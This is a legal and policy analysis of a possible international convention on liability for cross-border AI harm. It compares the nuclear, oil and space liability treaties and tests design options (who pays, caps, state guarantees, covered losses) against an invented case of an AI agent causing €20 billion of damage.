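# An international convention on liability for AI harm: proposals, design choices and obstacles

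## What a liability convention does, and what has been proposed for AI

A civil liability convention is a treaty in which states agree who pays when a dangerous activity causes damage, especially damage that crosses a border. Governments have concluded such treaties for oil tankers and nuclear reactors but not for artificial intelligence, and as of December 2026 no complete draft of an AI liability convention appears to be public. Existing proposals are partial and consist of academic papers, plans for broader AI treaties, and model bills for national legislatures.

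The case for a treaty starts from the mismatch between where AI is developed and where it can cause harm. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), while people almost everywhere use the models or are affected by other people's use of them. Damage in one state from an activity in another is called transboundary harm. Its victims need a defendant, a court willing to hear them and a way to collect compensation, and they may be unable to get any one of these when the defendant is in another state. The likely defendants are the developer (the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it) and the deployer (the company or public body that uses the model in a product, service or operation).

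### How a liability treaty works

Under a civil liability treaty, the victim sues someone, normally a company, in an ordinary national court. The states bound by the treaty (its parties) write the agreed rules into their own law, so their judges all apply the same rules. This differs from state responsibility, which is a state's duty to remedy the effects of its own breach of international law, and from state liability, which is a state's duty to pay compensation even where it broke no rule. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects is a state liability treaty, under which one government claims against another.

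The nuclear conventions are the most developed of the civil liability conventions, and Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines them as a possible pattern for AI. The conventions make the operator liable, which in liability treaties means the person who controls the dangerous activity, and bar claims against everyone else. Lawyers call this channelling. A family living near a reactor can sue the power company, for example, but not the firm that supplied a faulty valve. The operator's liability is strict, so the family need not prove that anyone was careless, but it must still prove its loss and that the accident caused it.

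A treaty can cap what the liable person must pay for one incident. It can also require financial security, which is insurance or a guarantee that the operator must hold before it starts work. Drafters can add a compensation fund or a promise of public money above that layer. According to Tran, the 1960 Paris Convention and the Brussels convention that supplements it provide for at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, at least €500 million from the state and at least €300 million from the member states together. The 1963 Vienna Convention leaves more of the figures to each state. Treaties can also set time limits on claims. Under the revised Paris rules, by Tran's account, victims generally have ten years to claim for property damage and thirty for personal injury, because radiation can take decades to make people ill.

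The remaining clauses concern courts. The nuclear conventions concentrate claims in the country where the accident happened, which spares victims and operators parallel lawsuits with different results. A judgment from that court does little for victims if the operator keeps its assets elsewhere, so parties to a liability treaty also agree to enforce one another's judgments. The claimant can take the judgment to a second country, where a court orders payment without trying the case again. For AI, this may be the most valuable obligation in the treaty, since the companies and their assets are often abroad.

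Tran traces the nuclear industry's acceptance of these terms to the United States of the 1950s. Firms hesitated to build reactors because the damages from one accident could exceed everything they owned, and insurers hesitated to cover a loss they could not predict. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which put a federal guarantee on top of private insurance. Victims could be paid without proving that the payer was at fault, and the industry could insure its risk. During the drafting of the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling all liability to the operator lets a negligent supplier escape liability. The other states never really answered this objection, but they judged quick and certain payment to be worth the unfairness.

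### A case for testing the options

An invented case makes it easier to see what each clause would do.

A developer in state A trains a frontier model. A company in state B deploys it as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human supervision. Power supplies and hospitals then fail in states C and D, causing €20 billion in losses. B, C and D are parties to an AI liability convention, but A is not. At first, nobody knows why the agent acted as it did. The model may have had a flaw, the deployer may have set it up badly, or an outsider may have manipulated it.

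Suppose first that there is no convention. A hospital in C sues at home. The judge has to decide whether the court has power over companies in A and B, and then which country's law applies (often that of the place where the damage occurred). That law may require proof of fault, and the evidence is on servers in A. If the hospital wins, it can collect only where a foreign court agrees to enforce the judgment. A hospital in D then has to bring its own case from the beginning, and may well lose on the same facts.

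The convention solves much of this. The courts of C and D apply the same rules, and B must enforce their judgments against the deployer. But A has no obligations under the convention, so enforcing a judgment against the developer depends on A's own law or on whatever assets the developer has in the other three states. The nuclear regimes had a similar problem. Tran notes that until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna systems ran separately, and an accident in a state belonging to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a state belonging to the other.

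The three nuclear layers together guarantee at least €1.5 billion, or 7.5% of the €20 billion loss. An AI convention with the same figures could leave the hospitals, the grid companies and their customers to bear the other €18.5 billion.

### What the existing treaties leave open

Each liability treaty now in force covers a particular source of damage, such as oil from a tanker, a nuclear incident or a falling satellite. None covers a software agent that brings down a hospital network. General international law is of limited help, because a claim against a state for breach requires a rule that the state itself has broken, and a state does not break a rule merely because a private company trains a model on its territory.

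The only general treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Two of its articles look relevant to compensation.

Under Article 9 each party must "ensure accountability and responsibility" for adverse impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the measures may include "civil, criminal and other liability regimes". These regimes are optional, and a state can satisfy the article with rules it already has. The article does not specify who pays or how much.

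Article 14 requires each party to make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI activities, but only so far as its other international obligations already require remedies, and only in a way "consistent with its domestic legal system". Under the second paragraph, authorised bodies must be able to obtain documentation about systems that can significantly affect human rights, and affected people must get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to a competent authority. These measures are useful to someone whom an automated system has refused a benefit. They do much less for a factory in D that lost a week's production to a blackout. Its owner would struggle to present the loss as a human rights violation, and the article does not make any company liable, provide for an insurer or require foreign courts to enforce a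 judgment.

The convention's scope is narrow in other ways. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the main principles or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this treatment of public and private users to the forum where states negotiated the text. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion has become harder to defend. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have sharpened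 the dispute over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing and before commercial release.

The convention also does not appear to bind anyone yet. In October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the Union is not a member state. When it ratified, the Union declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, a regulation that imposes safety duties and fines but gives victims no claim for damages.

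The convention leaves one way, in principle, to add a liability protocol. Its preamble describes it as a framework that "may be supplemented by further instruments", and under Article 23 the parties are to consult on supplementing it. However, negotiators would have to write practically every clause of the protocol from scratch.

The proposed EU AI Liability Directive might have filled the gap for part of the world, but the European Commission withdrew it. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation. Members of the European Parliament have asked for its return, and *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026. Even if revived, the directive would bind only EU member states, so it would not oblige a court in state A to do anything.

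### The proposals so far

*Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026), a lawyers' briefing from December, describes cross-border disputes already emerging over data centres, computing capacity and AI models "without a global consensus on AI regulation".

No government or international body appears to have officially called for a liability treaty. The closest call is a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed on 21 September 2026, initiated by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and a possible new institution under the United Nations. The article mentions no request about compensation. The United States, China, Britain and France did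 not sign the statement, and the first two are home to most of the developers a liability treaty would have to cover.

There is also little academic work on the subject. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, observe that very few proposals for AI governance discuss treaty design. They focus on the framework convention, a general treaty that states later fill in with more specific agreements. People have drafted complete AI treaties, but for purposes other than liability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. An earlier paper, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), proposed a fund as a way around the difficulty of fitting AI into liability law.

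The table compares these texts. A dash means that a text's title, abstract or published account gives no such term.

| Proposal or instrument | Date | Who would pay | Cap on payment | Fund | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* | Nov 2019 | — | — | Yes, as the central idea | Academic paper |
| European Commission, AI Liability Directive | 2022, later withdrawn | The provider or user at fault | — | — | Draft EU directive |
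| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Nov 2023 | — | — (the cap is on computing power) | — | Draft treaty for a moratorium |
| Villalobos and Maas | Feb 2024 | — | — | — | Plan for a framework convention |
| Council of Europe | Sept 2024 | Left to each state | — | — | Signed treaty, not in force |
| Tran | Jan 2026 | Left open | Left open | Favoured in principle | Academic paper |
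| Statement by 22 leaders | Sept 2026 | — | — | — | Non-binding statement |

Most of the cells that matter to a negotiator are empty. Some of the missing terms can be found in model laws for national legislatures and in schemes under which several parties share the loss that remains after a fund runs out, but neither is a convention.

### Tran's diagnosis

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics comes closest to treating the problem as a whole. Tran argues that researchers and regulators have concentrated on preventing AI harm, through risk lists, audits and impact assessments, and have said little about who is responsible once harm occurs, what compensation would be fair and whether victims can get it in time. The existing debate on liability, Tran adds, is mostly confined to individual countries. Tran focuses on outsiders whom an AI system injures rather than developers or deployers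 that lose money on their own products.

Tran thinks cross-border harm is inherent in how companies build and sell AI. One foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other firms build their products, can underlie medical, financial and military applications in many countries, so a flaw in it is present in every copy. A firm in Southeast Asia might build a health chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, the local firm is a fairly clear defendant, but the American developer's position is unsettled. States with weak regulators can also become sources of harm to others, and bad outputs from one system can end up in the training data of the next. Tran concludes that such harms will grow more frequent and more severe. The mechanisms are plausible, but the paper offers no count of incidents or losses to show this trend. The real dispute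 it describes is small. An Australian mayor threatened to sue over a false bribery story from ChatGPT but did not go through with it.

Tran sorts the harms with a scheme from Louis W. Pauly, who classifies risks by how complex they are and how long the response to them takes.

- **Low complexity, short response.** The victims and losses are easy to identify. Insurers have begun to sell cover for chatbot errors, and private markets can handle much of this type.
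- **Low complexity, long response.** Pauly's example is a nuclear accident. Insurance works up to a point, and the state stands behind it.
- **High complexity, short response.** Financial crashes and attacks on critical infrastructure belong here. Governments improvise, sometimes together and sometimes at one another's expense.
- **High complexity, long response.** Environmental decline is the model, and the AI counterparts include entrenched bias and the slow corruption of public information. Everyone has a reason to leave the cost to someone else.

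Tran concedes that AI will not stay within one type of risk, and the invented case is an example. A sudden failure of power grids belongs to the third type, for which the paper's precedent is emergency coordination by the International Monetary Fund. Yet the hospitals can add up their losses and name the patients who died, which is what makes a risk insurable under the first two types. The scheme explains well why no single remedy fits all AI harm, but it gives a drafter much less help in choosing a remedy for a particular disaster.

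Tran takes four principles from the older regimes, each of which faces an objection. Strict liability means victims do not have to prove fault inside an opaque system, but it may seem unfair to developers who could not have foreseen the harm, and it may slow the industry. Compensation funds can pay victims when nobody can trace the cause of the harm, but they need a source of money. Channelling directs all claims to one party, which is simpler for victims but may ruin a small company if it is the party held liable. International pooling spreads the largest losses, but rival powers may be unwilling to take part.

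Tran discusses the funding objection most fully. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine-sharing programme Covax set up no-fault schemes that paid people injured by vaccines, even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Tran admires the speed of these schemes but doubts that the justification for them applies to AI. Mass vaccination is a public good, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit, and a public guarantee would let them keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Tran makes an exception for AI that governments benefit from directly or are deeply involved in developing. This argument seems right, but it applies only to public money and not to a fund that developers pay for themselves.

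Tran's paper is "deliberately conceptual and diagnostic rather than prescriptive". It proposes no specific institution because the political and economic barriers to agreement are so high, chiefly competition between the United States and China. In the conclusion, Tran predicts that an effective regime will probably combine strict liability, pooled compensation, targeted channelling and international risk-sharing, but gives no figures or thresholds for these and does not specify who would be liable.

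This leaves open the hardest question, which is who should bear liability. A nuclear operator is a large company with a licence, a site and an insurer, whereas the business that deploys an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. Tran describes finding the right place to channel liability in such an industry as "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". In the hypothetical case, channelling every claim to the deployer in B gives the hospitals a defendant covered by the treaty, but that defendant may have far less than €20 billion. Channelling claims to the developer in A probably gives them a richer defendant, but A has no treaty obligation to them.

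## Choosing who pays: the developer, the deployer or the state

A treaty can allocate the cost of AI damage in four basic ways. It can make the developer pay, make the deployer pay, or require the state where the developer is based to pay the victims' states directly. It can also name one company as the operator, make it pay first and require its state to cover any shortfall. The choice depends on who could have prevented the harm, who has enough money and whom a victim can take to court. For AI these may be three different parties, so the single liable operator used in nuclear treaties would be hard to copy.

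### Direct payment by the developer's state

The precedent for making the state pay is the 1972 space liability convention. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) examines how it applies to spacecraft that run on AI. Claims go to the "launching state", which must pay for any damage on the ground even if it only provided the launch site for a foreign company. Under a comparable AI rule, state A would pay states C and D for damage from any model that a company trained in A.

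A government can usually raise more money than a company, so making the state pay is the least likely option to leave victims short. Whether it would prevent harm is less clear. A can order tests or block a release, but its officials do not design the model and may know only what the developer tells them. Victims also lose control of their claims, since the hospital in C has to wait for its own government to take up the case, and that government may want something else from A. Suttenberg (2016) discusses clean-up costs in Germany that the liable operator cannot fully cover, which Germany can either bear itself or claim from France. Suttenberg thinks Germany should win such a claim, but probably only after years.

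Governments have several reasons to refuse direct liability, the most obvious being that taxpayers would be insuring private companies. Tran adds that public money may encourage carelessness and may even lead states to compete by weakening their rules. The concern about weaker rules applies more to a shared fund than to direct liability, because a state that pays all the damages for its own developers has a good reason to supervise them.

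Governments also object to paying for what they do not control. Li considers a spacecraft guided by an AI system from a company based in another country. The launching state might escape liability by arguing that the system acted on its own, so the state broke no standard of care. Or it might owe compensation for a decision it had no control over, just because the rocket left from its territory. Li finds both results unfair and proposes re-examining the rule of liability without fault. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, in a 2021 paper that Li cites, see no particular difficulty, since the state must pay for ground damage however autonomous the object was. Their reading of the treaty seems right, but Li's complaint is about fairness, and a finance minister considering a similar convention on AI would surely raise it. The objection is stronger for AI, because a government knows when a rocket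 is about to leave its territory but may learn of a new model only on the day of release.

Direct state liability would also be largely a promise by two governments, those of the United States and China, to compensate everyone else.

### Payment for a failure to supervise

A state that does not accept direct liability for every accident may still owe compensation for failing to supervise a developer. This second basis, called state responsibility, is harder to prove. Under direct liability, the injured state has to show that a model from the developer's state caused the damage. Under state responsibility, it must also show that the developer's state owed it a duty and breached it, and that the breach led to the damage. The duty is probably due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. What reasonable care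 means for AI is unsettled.

If A's regulator had received test reports in which the agent attacked hospital networks, and had still let the developer release it, C would have a serious claim. If the regulator had ordered sensible tests and the agent had passed them, C would probably have no claim, even though the damage was the same. Under direct liability, A would pay in both cases. States can therefore accept the supervision claim more easily than direct liability, but victims' governments will find it hard to win, partly because A holds the evidence of what its regulator knew.

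A convention can leave intact a claim against a state for negligent supervision. Article 16bis of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) preserves the parties' rights and obligations under general international law. With a similar clause in an AI convention, a state could make every payment the convention requires and still face such a claim. AI-producing states would probably ask instead for a clause under which these payments settle all claims. The victims' states should be wary of agreeing, since they might be giving up an uncapped claim for a capped payment.

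### The case for channelling claims to the developer

The developer usually has more money than the deployer and more control over the model. It chooses the training data, tests for dangerous behaviour and decides who gets access. The deployer controls the setting. It decides whether to connect the agent to a hospital's systems, what permissions to give it and whether a person watches it work. Each can therefore prevent some accidents that the other cannot. The deployer is often easier to sue but usually has less money to pay damages.

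Channelling liability to the operator lets victims collect compensation before anyone has established who was at fault. Under Article 6 of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, national law may also let victims claim directly against the operator's insurer. The operator can recover what it has paid from someone else (a right of recourse) only if that person is an individual who intended to cause the damage, or if a contract expressly provides for recovery.

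The explanatory memorandum that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency publishes with the treaty gives two main reasons for this design. Nuclear insurance is limited, and channelling uses all of it to cover the operator, so builders and suppliers need not buy their own. Channelling also avoids long rounds of suits and countersuits over who is legally liable. Both reasons apply to AI. A single frontier model may have thousands of deployers, and insuring each of them against the same flaw would be wasteful, perhaps impossible. In the invented case, the hospital could claim while investigators were still arguing over the cause.

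The memorandum also describes nuclear operators as "in the best position to ensure the safety" of their installations, and it exempts the firms that build and supply those installations. Channelling AI claims to the developer would reverse this arrangement, because the supplier would pay and the company running the system would be exempt. The nuclear treaties are therefore a good precedent for having one defendant but a poor one for choosing the developer. Supporters of channelling claims to the developer have to argue that control over the model matters more than control over its use. This is plausible for a flaw in every copy of the model, but much less so for an agent that was harmless until a deployer gave it the wrong permissions.

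### Careless deployers and unreachable developers

If all claims go to the developer, a deployer that switched off monitoring to save money owes the hospitals nothing. Germany and Austria objected to the Paris Convention on the same ground, that it would shield negligent suppliers from claims. According to Tran, who relies on Louis Pauly's work, the two states also worried that channelling would impose more liability on the operator than it could bear.

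Treaty records fit this account, although they do not reproduce the negotiations. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database's *Protocol to amend the Convention on Third Party Liability*, Germany kept a reservation to the channelling rules, which excluded or changed their effect for Germany, until 13 December 2021. Austria never joined. The University of Oregon's *Convention On Third Party Liability In The Field Of Nuclear Energy* lists it as having signed the 1960 convention and the protocols of 1964 and 1982 without ratifying any of them. *Nuclear liability*, from the Austrian infrastructure ministry (BMIMI), explains that Austria stayed out because it objects to exclusive channelling, to liability caps and to the rule that sends victims to courts in the operator's country. Under Austrian law, suppliers and maintenance companies can be liable in certain cases.

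Greece still has a reservation to the channelling rules that suggests a possible compromise. Greek law may keep people other than the operator liable, but only if the operator's insurance or the state covers them in full, including the cost of fighting unjustified claims. A victim can therefore win a judgment against a negligent supplier, but the supplier pays nothing. The United States has a similar system, known as economic channelling. Under the stricter legal channelling, victims cannot sue a supplier even when it is at fault. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* traces that approach to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum.

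Economic channelling lets a court name the party at fault, but it gives that party no financial reason to be careful. Channelling was still disputed in 1999, when more than 200 people from 50 countries met in Budapest to discuss reforming nuclear liability. *Reform of Civil Nuclear Liability* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2000) notes in its foreword that critics had begun to attack channelling itself, until then a cornerstone of the regime. States nevertheless kept it when they revised the Paris Convention in 2004.

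For AI, a wider right of recourse would be better. The developer would pay the victims first and then recover the money from a grossly negligent deployer, whether or not their contract provided for it. This would make no difference to the hospitals. The developer could still recover only as much as the deployer was able to pay.

The other main objection is that channelling may leave victims with no defendant they can collect from. If A stays outside the convention, a ban on suing the deployer removes the only defendant against which B's courts must enforce a judgment. A small deployer could pay only a small part of the loss, but that is better for victims than a €20 billion judgment against the developer that no court in A will enforce.

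A conditional ban on suing deployers would deal with some of these problems. If the developer had placed insurance or other security in a state bound by the treaty, victims could sue only the developer. Otherwise the deployer would remain liable. This would give deployers a strong reason to buy from developers that had provided the security. Article 4(e) of the Paris Convention already lets liability move to an insured party. A company transporting nuclear material can become liable in place of the operator if national law allows it, the operator consents, the public authority approves and the required insurance is in place.

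### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

In October 2020, the European Parliament sent the European Commission a draft regulation that would have kept both companies liable. IISTL's *EU Parliament suggests civil liability regulation for artificial intelligence*, a commentary by the shipping lawyer Simon Baughen, reproduces the draft's main articles.

The draft covered two kinds of operator. A frontend operator had some control over the risk of running the system and benefited from running it, which roughly describes a deployer. A backend operator continuously defined the technology's features and provided data and essential support. That fits a developer that offers its model as an online service, though the draft applied to backend operators only where EU product liability law did not already cover them. Both kinds were strictly liable for high-risk systems, which an annex was to list,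 and both had to be insured. Neither could avoid this liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. For other systems, an operator was liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. If an outsider had tampered with such a system and could not be traced or had no money, the operator still had to pay.

The draft also provided for joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole sum from any one of several liable operators, who can then recover the others' shares from them. This suits a convention because the hospital could sue whichever company was within reach, but both companies would have to insure against the same accident, which the Paris drafters wanted to avoid. The draft's caps were also low. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or economic loss, so a hospital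 that lost €10 million would have had to bear most of it.

Baughen worried that the EU draft would clash with existing treaties because it made no exception for claims under the maritime liability conventions. A collision involving an autonomous ship could have fallen under strict liability in EU law, although the 1910 collision convention requires fault. An AI convention would need a clause on which treaty prevails, like the one for transport agreements in Article 6(b) of the Paris Convention.

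The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's approach. It based its own proposed directive on fault and has since withdrawn it. The Parliament's 2020 draft is now mainly useful for its definitions of an AI operator.

### The operator first, then its state

The fourth allocation comes from the Paris Convention. Under Article 10(c), if the operator's insurance is missing or too small, the state where the reactor stands must cover the shortfall up to a limit of at least the treaty's minimum liability, normally €700 million. The article does not oblige the state to pay for losses above that limit.

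Governments can accept this more easily than direct liability because they know their maximum exposure and can check the operator's insurance before anything goes wrong. Victims gain a second source of money, and Article 7(j) spares them a separate lawsuit for each source. Article 13(j) prevents a state sued under the convention from claiming immunity in the competent court, although the state can still resist seizure of its property.

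The state where the reactor is located also designates the operator, normally the licence holder, and courts must accept its choice. For AI, the same rule would avoid long arguments over who controls a system, but a government might be tempted to designate a subsidiary with few assets. A treaty that copied the rule would also need the state guarantee, which reduces that temptation by making the state cover the shortfall if the operator cannot pay.

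It is less obvious which state should back an AI operator than a nuclear one, because a reactor has one location. If the operator is the deployer, B's taxpayers back a model that a foreign company designed, but if it is the developer, the duty falls on A, which has not joined the convention. Tran reports a similar dispute over whether a state with little or no nuclear industry should be liable for larger and riskier nuclear facilities elsewhere.

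### Open-weight, fine-tuned and state-run models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall or correct the copies afterwards, and it may have no contract with users beyond a licence, so it can do little to prevent harm after release. If it had to pay for harm from every later use, open release might stop altogether. But if the treaty exempted it, any developer could avoid liability by publishing its weights, and victims could claim only from whichever small firm had run the copy.

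The Parliament's draft tended to exempt developers that publish a model and then provide no further service, perhaps by accident. Such a developer does not define the model's features "on a continuous basis", so it would not have been a backend operator, though product liability law might still have covered it. A compromise would make the developer liable for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed before release, and the deployer liable for the rest. But this would lead to disputes about fault, which channelling is meant to avoid.

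Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular job, and it can also strip out safeguards. A company that modifies a model could be treated as its new operator, by analogy with Article 5 of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability. Under that article, when nuclear fuel or waste has passed through several installations and causes damage at the latest one, the earlier operators are not liable. During transport, liability can pass to another operator by written contract. Unlike nuclear fuel, which leaves the first site when it moves to the second, a fine-tuned model is a copy and may carry the original's flaws.

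Drafters would also have to decide how much a company must modify a model before liability passes to it from the original developer. If a few hours of fine-tuning were enough, developers would encourage every customer to do it. A safer rule would keep the original developer liable until another company with its own insurance has agreed in writing to take on the liability.

When a government runs the model, the main argument against state liability disappears, because the government chose to use the system and benefits from it. Tran argues against using public money but makes an exception for such deployment and for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. State immunity is still an obstacle, because one state's courts generally cannot try another state for its governmental acts. A clause like Article 13(j) would allow the lawsuit, but the victim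 would still depend on the foreign government's willingness to pay.

Military systems will be the hardest to include. According to the memorandum, the Paris Convention has no specific provision on military installations, and only its preamble refers to peaceful purposes. A similar gap in an AI treaty would be risky, because an army and a bank may use the same commercial model. The treaty should specify whether the developer remains liable when the deployer is a government.

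### Who pays in the invented case

Some assumed figures show how each choice affects compensation for the €20 billion loss. The deployer in B has €300 million of insurance and no other assets. The developer has €30 billion in assets, of which €1 billion is in B, C and D. A's courts enforce judgments from C and D only if A joins the convention. The companies' liability is uncapped. If there is a state guarantee, it tops up the operator's insurance to €700 million.

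| Who is liable under the treaty | Result if A stays out | Result if A joins |
|---|---|---|
| A's government | A pays nothing; victims bear €20 billion | A's taxpayers pay €20 billion |
| The developer only | Developer pays €1 billion; victims bear €19 billion | Developer pays €20 billion |
| The deployer only | Deployer's insurer pays €300 million; victims bear €19.7 billion | The same |
| The deployer, with a guarantee from B | Insurer pays €300 million and B €400 million; victims bear €19.3 billion | The same |
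| Both companies | They pay €1.3 billion together; victims bear €18.7 billion | They pay €20 billion together |

If country A stays out of the convention, victims bear at least €18.7 billion of the loss whichever rule the drafters choose. Holding both the developer and the deployer liable recovers the most, while making A's government liable recovers nothing. If A joins, the developer can pay in full, and the choice between the developer and A's government is mostly about whether shareholders or taxpayers should bear the loss.

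The guarantee is awkward for B because its taxpayers contribute €400 million towards damage from a model that a company in A designed, and the victims still recover only 3.5% of their losses. Making the developer the operator, with A as guarantor, would not help in this case, because A owes nothing if it is not a party to the treaty, and if it is a party, the developer can pay without A's help. A state guarantee is useful mainly when the operator cannot afford the compensation it owes.

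The cause of the failure matters more to the companies than to the hospitals. Suppose A joins, the treaty channels all claims to the developer, and investigators later find that the deployer gave the agent the wrong permissions. The developer has already paid €20 billion. Even if its contract lets it recover from the deployer and the insurance covers that claim, it gets back €300 million and loses €19.7 billion because of the deployer's mistake. A developer facing that risk would charge deployers for it or refuse to supply those it did not trust.

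## Defining the harm covered, and the exceptions for war, terrorism and misuse

Even a developer with €30 billion pays nothing if the treaty doesn't cover its model, the event or the kind of loss. It also pays nothing if the treaty exempts damage with a particular cause, such as war. Lawyers call such an exception an exoneration. Drafters of an AI convention can borrow much of the nuclear and oil treaties' wording on incidents and damage, but they should be far more careful with the exonerations. The 1969 oil convention exempts damage caused by sabotage, and deliberate misuse is one of the main ways people fear AI could cause a catastrophe.

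### Which models

A convention need not cover every AI system. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability covers only exceptional risks that ordinary liability law handles badly. Its explanatory memorandum, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), gives the example of radioisotopes for medicine and industry, which are excluded because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and ordinary insurance already covers them. An AI convention can likewise exclude low-risk systems, such as a chatbot that might misquote a shop's refund policy.

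Drafters can set the convention's scope with a computing threshold, a capability test or a list. A computing threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can check it before release to learn whether it must insure, but the threshold goes out of date as companies learn to get the same ability from less computing. A capability test measures what the model can do, which matters more to victims, but experts may disagree about the result until something goes wrong.

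The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American state legislatures, uses both a computing threshold and a capability test. It applies to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and controls a frontier model. The model must handle at least two kinds of cognitive task and be capable of catastrophic harm, as the bill defines it. The capability test is easy to meet after a disaster, since a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of one. Before a disaster, a developer could argue that its model fell short. A firm that had never carried out a training run above the computing threshold would owe nothing under the bill, however dangerous its model was.

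The Paris Convention covers a list of installations, such as reactors and fuel factories, and a committee of governments can add or remove items. Fusion plants are not currently on the list. The committee decides by mutual agreement, so a single party can block a change. If an AI convention had a committee with the same rule, a developer's home state could veto coverage of that developer's models.

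A better arrangement would use the computing threshold to decide who must insure before release and the capability test to decide who is liable afterwards. The committee could change the threshold by majority vote. Some liable developers would have no insurance, but that is better for victims than exempting those developers from liability.

### What counts as one incident

The nuclear and oil treaties use almost the same words to define an incident as any occurrence, or series of occurrences with the same origin, that causes damage. The oil definition comes from the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1969), which countries have since replaced with a 1992 version.

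The phrase about the same origin matters because liability caps and insurance usually apply to each incident. According to the memorandum, a release of radiation that stops and starts again is one incident if it comes from a single phenomenon. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so thousands of failures in different countries could share an origin. Suppose a treaty limited liability to €700 million per incident. All the victims in C and D would share that amount if the failures counted as one incident, but the limit would rise to €2.8 billion if a court treated the power failure and the hospital failure in each country as separate incidents. The treaty could settle this in advance, for example by counting all the damage one flaw causes in a country within a set number of days as a single incident.

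The definition also affects time limits. Under the 1969 oil convention, claims had to be brought within six years of the incident, or of the first occurrence if the incident was a series of them. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a patient injured by a diagnostic model more than six years after its fault began could not bring a claim.

### Which losses

Article 1 of the Paris Convention, as published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, lists six kinds of damage: death or injury, property damage, economic loss that follows from either of these, the cost of restoring a damaged environment, income lost by people who depend directly on that environment, and the cost of preventive measures. The law of the court hearing the case decides how far victims can claim for the last four, but no party may exclude any of them altogether.

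The most expensive dispute for AI would be over pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage to one's own property. In the memorandum's example, a nuclear incident damages a factory building and stops production, and the owner can claim the lost income. Under the same definition, the owner of an undamaged factory in D that stopped because the grid failed would have no claim. Suppose that, of the €20 billion loss in the invented case, €5 billion comes from deaths, injuries and damaged equipment, together with their financial consequences, and the rest is pure economic loss. The Paris definition would exclude three-quarters of the total before any cap applied.

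Two other nuclear treaties allow claims for further economic loss where the court's general law permits them. According to the memorandum, the Paris categories are generally thought to include such loss already. That may be true for radiation, but the categories would not cover the same kind of loss from a blackout.

Some limit is still justified, because a blackout costs money to a factory, its customers and their customers, and an insurer cannot price an endless chain of losses. The Paris rule on the environment suggests where to stop. Fishermen who cannot sell contaminated fish may claim, even though they did not own the fish in the sea, but the firm that supplies the fishermen may not. An AI convention could treat a power grid or a payment network the same way, allowing claims by businesses connected to it but not by businesses that only trade with them.

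Neither treaty mentions data. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, the court would apply its own law to decide whether the hospital has lost property, so the same claim might succeed in one country and fail in another. The convention should list the cost of restoring data, and losses suffered while the data is unavailable, as separate kinds of damage.

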